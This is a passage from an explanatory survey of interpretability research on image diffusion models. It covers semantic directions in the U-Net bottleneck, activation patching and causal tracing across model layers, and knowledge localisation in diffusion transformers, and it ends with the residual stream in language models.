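x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · n.

The number α_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, often step 1,000, where hardly anything of the photograph remains. To generate a new picture, the program begins at the last step with pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network receives x_t and returns ε_t, its estimate of the noise. Removing that estimate gives a prediction of the finished picture:

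P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_t) / √α_t.

Suppose √α_t is 0.8, √(1 − α_t) is 0.6, and one pixel of x_t has the value 1.0. If the network estimates the noise at 0.9, the predicted pixel is (1.0 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575.

Early predictions are rough, so the program moves only a little way towards them, by putting back slightly less noise than there was before:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + D_t, where D_t = √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_t.

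Some versions add new random noise at every step. Without it, the same starting noise always leads to the same picture, and the program can run the steps in reverse to find starting noise that leads to a given photograph. Researchers can therefore edit real photographs as well as generated pictures.

In a typical U-Net for faces, a 256 × 256 pixel image enters as 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel. The bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers, the same size as layer 4 of the GANs that Bau and colleagues dissected. Larger networks have more channels there, which is why Schaerf gives a figure of 81,920. Here h_t stands for the bottleneck activations at step t.

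There were good reasons to doubt that diffusion models had a latent space with meaningful directions. The starting noise has as many numbers as the picture, and changing it to suit a description tends to distort the picture or alter the wrong thing. The network is trained only to estimate noise, which does not require it to summarise what a picture shows.

### A shift that cancels itself out

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, first considered shifting the noise estimate at each step. They proved that this has almost no effect, because ε_t enters the update twice, with a minus sign in P_t and a plus sign in D_t. If the shift is Δε, the next picture changes by only

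Δx = [√(1 − α_t − β_t) − √(1 − α_t)] / √(1 − β_t) · Δε,

where β_t is the small share of noise that belongs to step t. With α_t = 0.5 and β_t = 0.001, the factor in front of Δε is about −0.0007. If the shift enters P_t alone, the factor is about −0.71, a thousand times as large.

Kwon and colleagues therefore changed the prediction and left the other term as it was. They also moved the shift from the noise estimate to the bottleneck:

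x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + D_t(h_t).

This method is called the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. It has to run the network twice at each step, once with the shift and once without.

To find a Δh_t for smiling, they used CLIP's vectors for phrases and pictures. Let ΔT be the difference between the vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and ΔI the difference between the vectors for the altered and the original prediction. An optimiser then minimised

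1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖),

which is zero when the picture has moved in exactly the direction of the phrase. A second term penalised unnecessary changes to the pixels. In most experiments a small extra network learned to compute Δh_t from h_t, using 1,000 pictures for each attribute, while the weights of the diffusion model stayed fixed. The shift acts only in the early part of a run, when the large-scale content takes shape. For a smile, that means from step 1,000 down to step 513.

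The method put smiles on faces and turned churches into factories and temples. It even worked on poodles and Yorkshire terriers, which barely smile in the training photographs. None of the pictures shown had been used to train the shifts. Kwon and colleagues also trained shifts for the other layers of the U-Net. Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the picture, and those from the tenth layer onwards caused severe faults. Shifts in the layers on either side of the bottleneck produced the intended changes but were difficult to tune. The bottleneck is therefore the most convenient place for these edits, although they also work in the layers next to it.

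### Four properties

Kwon and colleagues reported four properties that make the h-space resemble a GAN's latent space. They compared some of these properties with the results of shifting the noise estimate in the same asymmetric way.

Homogeneity means that one shift has the same effect on different pictures. A shift Δh_t optimised to make the person in one photograph smile also produced smiles when added to photographs of other people. A shift of the noise estimate, optimised in the same way, distorted the other photographs. Averaging the shifts from 20 random pictures worked almost as well as computing a separate shift for each picture.

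One test of linearity was to multiply the shift for "smiling" by different numbers. Larger multiples gave broader smiles, and negative ones removed them, although training had never included negative values. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" together produced a face with all three attributes.

Robustness is about how images respond to shifts in random directions. Random noise as large as the smile shift changed faces only slightly when added to the bottleneck, but ruined them when added to the noise estimate. Noise three times as large at the bottleneck changed the faces in various ways but left them realistic. This robustness is useful for editing, but it also means that a realistic result is no evidence that a direction represents anything.

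Because the shift is consistent across timesteps, it need not vary from step to step. Averaging it over all the editing steps and using that one vector throughout gave nearly the same results. The match was poorer for changes that took a face far from the training photographs, such as a Pixar cartoon style. Each step's own shift also moved further from the average as generation proceeded.

The evidence for all four consists almost entirely of displayed examples. Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare their edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. For expressions such as smiling, 94.9% of answers favoured the bottleneck edits overall, and for larger changes such as the Pixar style, 63.1% did. But the survey didn't test whether the directions have stable meanings. The bottleneck edits also scored higher on similarity to the text description,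 0.921 against 0.813 for smiling, but this score came from CLIP, which had also guided the search for the shifts.

A more basic difficulty is that the optimiser selected each shift for its effect. It could adjust tens of thousands of numbers at every step, so it might produce a smile through a mechanism that the network never uses when it generates a smiling face without the shift. The experiments show that people can control smiles by changing the bottleneck, but not that the network represents smiles along the same direction.

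### Directions in the network's own activations

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, came closer to settling this by deriving directions from the network itself, without CLIP. They used three methods, mainly on a model trained on celebrity faces.

One method was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of points varies most. They generated many faces, recorded h_t at every step and computed the components for each step separately. Several of the leading components controlled pose, gender, age or smiling. Apart from smiling, all the effects they observed were global, with no local changes such as a closing eye.

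For local changes they turned to the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives

J_t = ∂ε_t / ∂h_t.

Each entry of the matrix J_t is the rate at which one number in the noise estimate changes with one number in the bottleneck. The singular value decomposition, J_t = U Σ Vᵀ, gives perpendicular directions, the columns of V, ranked by how strongly a small push along each one changes the output. For this network the matrix would have about 6.4 billion entries, so Haas and colleagues computed the top directions by repeated multiplication, without storing the matrix. Some directions opened and closed the eyes, and others raised the eyebrows. Each direction was computed from a single picture but had similar effects on others.

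Both methods leave it to people to look at the results and supply names. The remaining method starts from names. A separate classifier labelled generated faces for 40 attributes, and another program estimated the pose of the head. Haas and colleagues then took faces that scored high and low on an attribute and averaged the differences between their activations:

v = (1/n) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻).

Adding v to the activations of a new face gave it glasses, a smile or a different age. A few labelled examples were enough to find the direction for smiling, whereas a comparable direction in the starting noise required more than 200. This experiment is close to the test needed for the translation claim, because the label came before the intervention. It also answers much of the worry about forced routes, since v is the average difference between faces the network generated without interference.

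The labels were not clean, however. In the training photographs, glasses go together with age and sex, and the direction for glasses changed all of them. Haas and colleagues corrected this by projection. To remove from a direction v_1 whatever it shares with another direction v_2, they computed

v_1⊥2 = v_1 − (⟨v_1, v_2⟩ / ‖v_2‖²) · v_2,

which leaves the part of v_1 at right angles to v_2. They then edited 100 random faces, repeated this ten times, and had CLIP score how much each of five attributes had changed. For the glasses direction the average changes were:

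| Attribute scored | Original direction | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Before the correction, the "glasses" direction changed age and gender twice as much as it changed glasses, so the name was a poor one. Only two of the five original directions, those for age and gender, had their largest effect on the attribute they were named after. After projection, all five did. But the corrected glasses direction changed the score for hats almost as much as the score for glasses, and more than the original direction had. Perpendicular directions can still have overlapping effects because the layers after the bottleneck are not linear. CLIP may also have confused hats with glasses, much as it mistook Kosuth's dark photographs of neon for bright ones in Boisnard's experiment.

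### Random directions of the same length

Any large enough change at the bottleneck might alter a face, so Haas and colleagues compared the two leading principal components with random directions of the same length. At the scale where the components changed pose and gender, the random directions made only minor differences. At larger scales, the random directions degraded the picture instead of changing its content. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, obtained realistic faces with tripled noise, but the networks differed, and the sizes of the changes may have differed too.

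The comparison shows that size alone does not explain the edits, but it is an easy test to pass. In a space of 32,768 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√32,768, or about 0.006. A random push therefore barely moves the activations along the smile direction or any other particular direction, whereas principal components are by definition the directions in which the network's own activations vary most. A harder comparison would use the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen faces. If that push changed the picture as much but in a way nobody could name, it would show that the principal components are special because the changes they produce are meaningful, and not just because those changes are large.

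### Swapping the whole bottleneck

Haas and colleagues also tested how much of a picture the bottleneck determines. They generated two faces, then generated them again with their bottleneck activations swapped at every step, keeping each picture's starting noise and the noise added along the way. The swap transferred gender and other prominent features but left the backgrounds in place. They concluded that the h-space is "not a complete latent representation", because it does not fully specify the picture.

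They show the swap for only one pair, but the conclusion almost certainly holds, since the skip connections bypass the bottleneck and the update rule uses x_t directly. Even perfect knowledge of the h-space would therefore leave part of every picture unexplained, and finding where the background comes from requires swaps at other layers. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, use the incomplete exchange to insert the content of one picture into another by combining their bottleneck features.

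*Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on removing haze from photographs, reports that replacing the bottleneck activations for clear pictures with those for hazy versions of the same scenes hardly changed the output. The paper's explanation is that the skip connections still supplied the information from the clear picture. This result may be compatible with the one on faces, because two strangers' faces differ in much that the bottleneck seems to encode, while a clear and a hazy view of one street contain the same objects. Testing only haze, however, would have suggested that the bottleneck hardly matters.

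### Editing without the asymmetry

For their main results, Haas and colleagues added each direction to the bottleneck once and let it affect both P_t and D_t, instead of using the asymmetric update (Asyrp). Asyrp produced stronger edits, but they got very similar results without it by adjusting the scale of the direction.

The proof that the two changes cancel doesn't rule this out, because it covers a single small step with x_t held fixed. Over hundreds of steps, the small effects left after cancellation can add up when they point the same way, and the network's input at each step is a picture that has already begun to change. The asymmetry therefore amplifies the effect of meaningful directions but isn't required for them to exist. This strengthens the case for the h-space, since the directions also work under the model's normal update rule.

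### How many directions people can name

Named examples reveal little about the directions that papers don't show. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide one of the few figures on these in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*. They trained a fixed number of directions per model without any labels. A second network, the reconstructor, compared a picture before and after a shift to identify which direction had caused the change. This pushed the directions to have distinct effects. A third network penalised unrealistic pictures.

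Sixteen people with a background in computer vision then judged the directions, with two people judging each one. They marked a direction as interpretable only if the change it produced was smooth, consistent across eight examples and easy to interpret.

| Pictures | Directions | Identified by the reconstructor | Marked interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 77% | 52% |
| Anime faces | 128 | 85% | 36% |
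| Celebrity faces | 256 | 93% | 28% |
| Dogs | 256 | 87% | 31% |

For celebrity faces, a machine could tell the 256 directions apart 93% of the time, while people gave a positive mark only 28% of the time. The accuracy is high partly because the training rewarded it. Even so, most of the directions that people could not interpret must have had some distinct and repeatable effect. Someone who holds the translation claim would expect this, at least for most directions.

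A more ordinary explanation is that some directions combine changes people can name. Zhang and colleagues deliberately asked for more directions than they thought the data contained, and many of those they got were blends, such as one that changed both the thickness and the width of a digit. Human concepts can describe such a blend, but it may still fail a test that requires an easy interpretation. The score does not distinguish these blends from changes that people have no words for.

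Even 256 directions span less than 1% of a bottleneck's 32,768 dimensions. That percentage may understate coverage, because the activations probably vary much more along some directions than others. It would be more useful to measure how much of that variation the named directions account for.

### Faces and other pictures

Most of the successes involve faces. Of the 33 attributes that Kwon and colleagues list with their settings, 19 concern photographs or paintings of people, 5 concern dogs, and 9 concern churches or bedrooms. They note that their edits mostly change the main object and seldom the overall style or the things around it. They could also edit images in a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. But a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange each had different activations, so they had to collect similar pictures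 before they could find a direction. Haas and colleagues likewise found that principal components and Jacobian directions were harder to interpret in models for churches and bedrooms.

One likely reason is that the face photographs are aligned, which also helped Besserve and colleagues group GAN channels. In closely cropped faces, the mouth falls in about the same cells of the 8 × 8 grid, so a fixed vector for the grid can change those cells and make anyone smile. No fixed set of cells corresponds to the bed in bedroom photographs. Homogeneity may therefore depend on the photographs as much as on the network.

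Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, measured some of this variation. They looked for small changes to the noisy picture x_t that have the largest effect on h_t, measuring the size of a change v as

‖v‖² = vᵀ Jᵀ J v,

where J is now the Jacobian of h_t with respect to x_t. The strongest directions for one picture define a local set of axes in the h-space, and they compared these axes between pictures and between steps. At the start of generation the axes for different pictures were similar, so an edit found on one picture worked on another. Later they diverged, and at 60% of the way up from the clean picture to pure noise the transferred edits were already unsatisfactory. The axes also stayed similar from step to step in a model of celebrity faces, but not in one trained on ImageNet. Consistency across timesteps is thus partly a property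 of simple collections of pictures.

Some of the edits also had side effects. Adding a beard turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data. Some directions in Stable Diffusion changed the image abruptly when the change should have been smooth.

### From U-Nets to transformers

Researchers still use the h-space. *FLUID* (2025) edits it to disguise people's identities in photographs, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on the asymmetric update of Kwon and colleagues. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended the method to overall style, which the original edits seldom affected. They trained a small network on hundreds of paintings by one artist, always with the prompt "A painting", to compute a shift at the bottleneck. Adding this shift during generation gives a picture the artist's general style.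 When Mansi and colleagues switched off 23 neurons for Van Gogh's style, they damaged unrelated pictures, so a style may be easier to add than to remove.

Lee and colleagues also plotted the bottleneck activations for 500 paintings by Van Gogh and 500 by Monet and found two well-separated clusters at every noise level they tried. The clusters show that the artist can be decoded from these activations. The evidence that the activations can cause the style comes from the edited pictures, though a separate procedure for preserving the content also affects how those pictures look.

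Many newer image generators, including FLUX and HiDream, use transformers instead of U-Nets. A transformer keeps a vector for each patch of the picture, and *Sprint* (2025) points out that every layer in the standard design processes all of these vectors. There is therefore no bottleneck to call the h-space. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests the patch vectors at a chosen layer and step as the nearest equivalent, but leaves extending its method to transformers for future work. These vectors form a much longer sequence than those in the h-space, and which layer to use is an open question.

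Others have looked for directions elsewhere in these models. *FluxSpace* (2024) takes them from the outputs of attention layers, where the patches exchange information with one another and with the prompt, and uses them to edit faces, among other things. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines the vectors that specify what the model should draw. Sparse autoencoders can be used to search any layer for features. Steering is therefore possible without the bottleneck, but the four properties were found in U-Nets. Park and colleagues left open whether the activations of transformers have the simple geometry that their method relies on.

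## Swapping activations between runs of an image generator

Activation patching does not require a bottleneck or a direction, so researchers can apply it to transformers as well as U-Nets. They use it to find which parts of a network carry a given difference between two pictures, such as a door's colour or a painter's style.

### How a swap works

Suppose that a text-to-image model makes picture A from the prompt "a red door" and picture B from "a blue door", with the same starting noise. The experimenter records one layer's activations at every denoising step of run A. Then they repeat run B, but overwrite that layer's activations with the recorded ones. If a(l, t) stands for the activations of layer l at step t, the patched run sets

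a_B(l, t) ← a_A(l, t) at every step t,

and the model computes everything else as usual. A red door in the new picture shows that the layer was enough to carry the difference in colour, while a blue one leaves its role open.

Both runs start from the same noise because different noise would also change the composition. Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model denoises the picture repeatedly, so from the second step onwards even the layers before layer l receive an altered picture. The final result therefore reflects both the copied activations and their effects on the model's computation over dozens of steps.

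The experiments below involve several kinds of layer. Self-attention layers pass information between patches of the image, and cross-attention layers pass information from the prompt to the patches. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately.

### Structure, content and surface

Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, swapped skip connections between runs of early versions of Stable Diffusion. The U-Net in these models has twelve skip connections, which the researchers swapped in four groups of three. They also swapped the bottleneck. In one example, picture A showed an elephant in a savannah and picture B showed a zebra.

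Copying the bottleneck activations from A into B had an almost imperceptible effect, although the same swap had transferred gender between faces in the model that Haas and colleagues studied. Swapping the three skip connections nearest the bottleneck also had little effect. Swapping the next three produced an animal with the silhouette of the elephant and the stripes of the zebra, in the savannah of picture A but with the colours of picture B. Swapping the third group caused random distortions, and swapping the outermost group had much the same effect as blending the pixels of the two pictures.

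Within the group that produced the striped elephant, two connections accounted for most of the effect. Swapping one alone transferred only the structure of the foreground, and swapping the other alone changed almost nothing, but together they determined the layout of the whole picture. Anyone testing connections one at a time would have dismissed the second, just as ablating single units misses those that can compensate for each other.

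Schaerf and colleagues also varied when the swap took place. Leaving the first or last 150 of the 1,000 steps out of the swap made little difference. The first half of the run determined the content of the foreground, and the second half determined the background.

The more important of the two connections holds 1,280 maps of 16 × 16 positions, or 327,680 numbers. When the experimenters plotted the maps, more than 90% had the same shape and differed only in intensity or sign. They suspect that much of the information is redundant. If so, describing the layout would take far fewer numbers than the layer contains.

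The evidence for what each group does consists of pictures shown in the paper. The paper's measurements cover style transfer, which aims to keep the content of one picture while following a prompt for a new style. With both connections swapped, the distance from the original picture was 0.57 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, and the match with the style prompt was 26.27. With only the first swapped, the distance was 0.67 and the match was 28.55. Swapping the second connection as well therefore preserved more of the original but weakened the match with the new style, which fits the account of what the two connections carry.

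Schaerf extended the experiment to other models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Kandinsky, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and swapped each layer in turn at every step. In almost all of them, some layers carried the structure of the image, others its content, and others its colours and surface details. The most important layers were late in the narrowing half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, but at the bottleneck and just after it in SDXL, and entirely in the widening half in Kandinsky. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are transformers and don't have these halves, but their layers specialised in the same way.

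No single layer determined the whole image in any of the models, so Schaerf distinguishes between a strict and a broad sense of synthesis. The models also differed from one another, which limits how far a map of one generator applies to others. For example, the bottleneck hardly mattered in Stable Diffusion 2 but did matter in SDXL. However, Schaerf judged the roles of the layers by eye, and the categories "structure", "content" and "surface" are broad enough to fit many kinds of change.

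### Tracing a word through the model

Causal tracing, a method that came from research on language models, starts from a damaged prompt. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to Stable Diffusion with three kinds of run:

- The clean run uses an intact prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh".
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the numbers that encode "Van Gogh", and the picture loses the style.
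- The restored run uses the corrupted prompt but copies the activations of one layer from the clean run at every step.

If the style returns, that layer was enough to bring it back. To measure this, Basu and colleagues used the CLIP-Score, which rates how well a picture x matches a caption c. The effect of restoring a layer is

| CLIPScore(x_restored, c) − CLIPScore(x_corrupted, c) |.

Basu and colleagues set the threshold for a "causal" layer with help from people, who judged whether restored pictures matched ten prompts for each attribute. The full test used 168 captions about objects, 560 about styles, 560 about colours and another set about actions. They did not focus on viewpoint and number, because the undamaged model often got these wrong. The results therefore describe what the model already did well.

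Basu and colleagues divided the U-Net into 70 layers and found that many of them, mostly in the widening half, could restore an attribute. Which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer at the bottleneck restored only actions. In a further test, they replaced the entire caption with noise in all the cross-attention layers after the restored one. Restoring a single convolutional block early in the U-Net still brought back the right object. They show only a few of these pictures, but the later layers had no usable prompt, so the object could come only from the copied activations.

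The result was much simpler for the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the U-Net. For all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer out of 24 layers could restore the picture, and only at the last word of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh").

Basu and colleagues checked this location by changing that layer's weights so that the encoder treated "Van Gogh" as "painting". The style disappeared from the pictures, but it remained when they made the same change to other self-attention layers. They could also update facts. After they edited the model to show Joe Biden as President of the United States, the match with Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29 and the match with Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23.

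However, the model could still draw what the edits were meant to replace or remove. After Basu and colleagues mapped "Eiffel Tower" to "Taj Mahal", the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris, and after they removed Van Gogh's style, "Starry night painting" still produced it. The layer they found seems to take in the name rather than store the information needed to draw what it refers to. It is also the first layer to receive the damaged word, so restoring its activations may work mainly because this repairs the prompt before the damage spreads.

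### Where tracing stopped working

A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the tracing on newer models and got different results (*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, 2024).

| Model | Text encoder | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | One causal layer | Many causal layers |
| SDXL | No single causal layer | About 5% of layers causal |
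| DeepFloyd | No single causal layer | No strongly causal layer |

The single causal layer appeared only in models with a single CLIP text encoder. It did not appear in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind of encoder called T5. DeepFloyd still follows its prompts, so information from the prompt must pass through its layers, perhaps through several of them together.

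Basu and colleagues therefore tried a different intervention, called LocoGen. It gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers another prompt, such as "a house in the style of a painting", while the rest still receive the prompt with Van Gogh in it. If the style disappears, those layers were needed to produce it. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which can form 54,740 sets of three. Basu and colleagues considered only sets of adjacent layers, which left 68.

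In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts. In SDXL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style and facts, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, one made with the intervention and one without, and confirmed the change in 92.58% of cases. They judged whether the attribute had changed, so the figure does not measure how much of the rest of the picture stayed the same.

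These results don't necessarily contradict the 2023 paper, which found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, because the two experiments test different things. Causal tracing tests whether one layer can restore an attribute when the prompt is damaged everywhere else, whereas LocoGen tests whether the attribute survives when a few layers never receive the word. A layer can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa, so neither result can replace the other.

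Even LocoGen did not find stable locations in DeepFloyd. Three layers starting at layer 6 controlled the picture for "the British Monarch", but the controlling layers for "the President of the United States" started at layer 12. Both prompts are about a head of state, so the location depended on the prompt rather than the kind of knowledge.

### Locations in diffusion transformers

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to PixArt-α (28 blocks of layers), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). They collected prompts for 1,108 artistic styles and 171 other targets: celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content.

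Instead of trying every set of blocks, they first ranked the blocks by how much a word such as "Batman" contributed to the picture through attention. For word j and image patch i, the contribution is

cont(i, j) = ‖ Σ_h attn_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h ‖,

where h runs over the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer), attn_h(i, j) is the weight that the patch gives to the word, v_h(j) is the information the word offers, and W_h converts this information into a change to the patch. Zarei and colleagues then gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, with "a character" in place of "the Batman", and checked whether Batman disappeared.

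Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the word from the top blocks affected copyrighted characters, places and celebrities more than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles, but Picasso's took six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve, nearly half of the model.

The 80% figure depends on the threshold for counting a style as gone. In a separate test with six blocks, the average style-similarity score fell only from 0.848 to 0.778. An exhaustive search of adjacent blocks reduced it to 0.767, so the ranking by attention had found blocks almost as influential as the best. But both drops are small compared with the starting score, and they are hard to judge without knowing how high two unrelated styles would score.

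The ability to draw words inside pictures, as on a shop sign, is narrower and turned out to be easier to locate. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) patches attention activations to trace these words to layers with less than 1% of a model's parameters. This result holds for U-Nets such as SDXL and DeepFloyd and for the transformer Stable Diffusion 3.

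### What the prompt leaves open

All these methods trace how a word in the prompt affects the picture. But prompts leave many details unspecified. "A photo of flowers", for example, specifies neither their colour nor their position. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, argue that adding the missing detail to the prompt hides how the model chooses it when the prompt leaves it out. They generated pictures from vague prompts, had a classifier label the results, and trained probes to predict the labels from each layer's activations. The probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters.

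Probes find only correlations, so Zaleska and colleagues also steered two to four of the self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to balance the people it drew. They measured the distance between the actual and desired proportions. For gender, steering reduced this distance from 0.564 to 0.087, where a 90 to 10 split would score about 0.564 against an even target. Steering self-attention layers can therefore change the gender of the people drawn. But a method that steers the bottleneck reached 0.046 in the same comparison, so the result doesn't prove that the model sets gender in self-attention.

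Prompts also rarely specify position or distance. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) investigated whether Stable Diffusion represents them internally, although its training included no depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 denoising steps, and kept 617 after removing faulty and unsuitable ones. Two other networks labelled the main object and the depth of the scene. Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the self-attention layers and tested them on 371 pictures.

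They measured the match between the predicted and the labelled object with the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in one region + pixels in the other),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. By the last step the average was 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for probes on an untrained network with random weights. It had already reached 0.84 at step 5, when a person could hardly make out anything in the noise.

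To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues changed it. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically in a 512-pixel-wide picture. Then they adjusted the self-attention activations in the widening half of the U-Net until the probe's output showed the object in the new place. They did this only in the first five steps and kept the prompt, noise and weights the same.

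The intervention usually moved the object. Over 1,855 interventions, the median Dice coefficient between the intended outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69. The original pictures scored 0.46 against the same outlines, because a shifted outline still overlaps the old one. The intervention closed a little over two fifths of the gap between that score and a perfect match. Intervening on depth, in all the self-attention layers during the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

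The experiment by Chen and colleagues is stronger evidence than the shifts that Kwon and colleagues trained, because those shifts were trained to change the picture itself. Chen and colleagues adjusted the activations only until the probe's output changed, so the movement of the object was an independent test. A random disturbance might damage a picture but would be unlikely to move a motorbike to a chosen spot. The experiment also changes a single property that has an ordinary name, which swapping a whole layer cannot do, so it counts against the translation claim for position and depth.

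### Choosing among 1,375 components

By 2026, researchers had turned from whole layers to smaller components. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, divided Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into 1,375 components, mostly attention heads and MLPs. They had trained a language model to answer questions about the coming picture from activations partway through the run. For two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "red door" and "blue door", they estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the language model's answer. They then swapped the highest-ranked components between the two runs at every step, and another AI model judged whether the attribute had changed. These are the success rates over five attributes:

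| Components swapped | Random choice | Ranked from the picture so far | Ranked from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

For the middle column, a model that reads images answered the same questions from the unfinished picture. The 32 components in the last row are 2.3% of the total, and choosing 32 at random hardly ever worked. Some components, especially the MLP in the first block, ranked near the top for every attribute, while others were specific to one.

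The shared components make the success rates harder to interpret. An early MLP processes almost everything in the picture, so copying its activations may transfer far more than the colour of a door. The two prompts differ in only one attribute and the noise is the same, so copying the whole of the other picture would also count as a success. Yamamoto and colleagues tested a single model and did not check the AI judge against human ratings.

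Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, combined patching, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders in one toolkit for text-to-image models, which makes such experiments easier to run and compare. They describe existing causal research on these models as fragmented and the internal mechanisms as poorly understood. One reason they give is that there are many places to intervene, because the system has several separate networks and an experimenter must choose a step as well as a layer.

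In their own case study, the best place to intervene depended on the prompt, as it did in DeepFloyd. They used about 1,000 prompts to train an edit that adds spectacles in SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL. For a picture of Simba, the cartoon lion, the edit worked in the narrowing half of the U-Net. For Jack Sparrow, the film pirate, it worked best in the widening half, but there the picture's match with its prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.25. The edit remained difficult for other prompts.

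### Location without a mechanism

A successful swap shows that a component is enough to carry a particular difference between two particular runs. Swaps can't reveal which layer produces a feature that both runs share, such as a blue sky that appears in both pictures.

A successful swap also doesn't prove that the model needs the component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that transformers can hold the same information in many components. Swaps at several layers may each succeed, and the layers' contributions can't be added up as shares of the whole. The review treats localisation as a common first step before other interventions, which fairly describes its value.

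Removing activations can test whether the model needs them. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the output of block 18 in a text-to-image model erased attributes such as curly hair or the season, and the later blocks did not recover them. It also describes a few image patches with exceptionally large activations. Deleting the largest activation did not visibly change the picture, so the size of an activation is a poor guide to its importance.

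Swapping activations can show that a component is both sufficient and necessary without explaining how it works. The experimenter copies hundreds of thousands of numbers without having to know what any of them stands for or how the next layer uses them. In the extreme case, copying the network's noise estimates at every step would turn picture B into picture A, because these estimates and the starting noise determine the result, but this would reveal nothing about how the model produces a picture. Similarly, finding the twelve blocks that carry Van Gogh's style lets us label those blocks, but it does not translate their activations into human concepts.

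Describing a mechanism would mean tracing the steps by which the words "Van Gogh" become brushstrokes. *DifFRACT* (2026) attempts something like this for FLUX.1. It uses transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using few active features, and traces how features in one layer influence those in another. The resulting graphs suggest interventions that steering a single feature would miss. For example, changing a target feature together with related features from the graph overrode an object's usual colour more often than changing the target alone. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the advantage was in the same direction but did not fully reproduce.

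## Patching and steering text generators

The effect of a patch is easier to measure in a text generator than in an image generator, because a text generator outputs a probability for each possible next token. Experimenters can calculate how far the patch shifts these probabilities instead of judging by eye whether a picture looks right.

### The residual stream

A language model keeps one vector for each token position in the text, and each layer adds something to that vector instead of replacing it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write this step as

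h_l = h_{l−1} + F_l(h_{l−1}),

where h_l is the vector after layer l and F_l is the layer's own contribution. Part of that contribution comes from attention and part from an MLP. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer it consists of the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added, so information from an early layer can still reach a late one.

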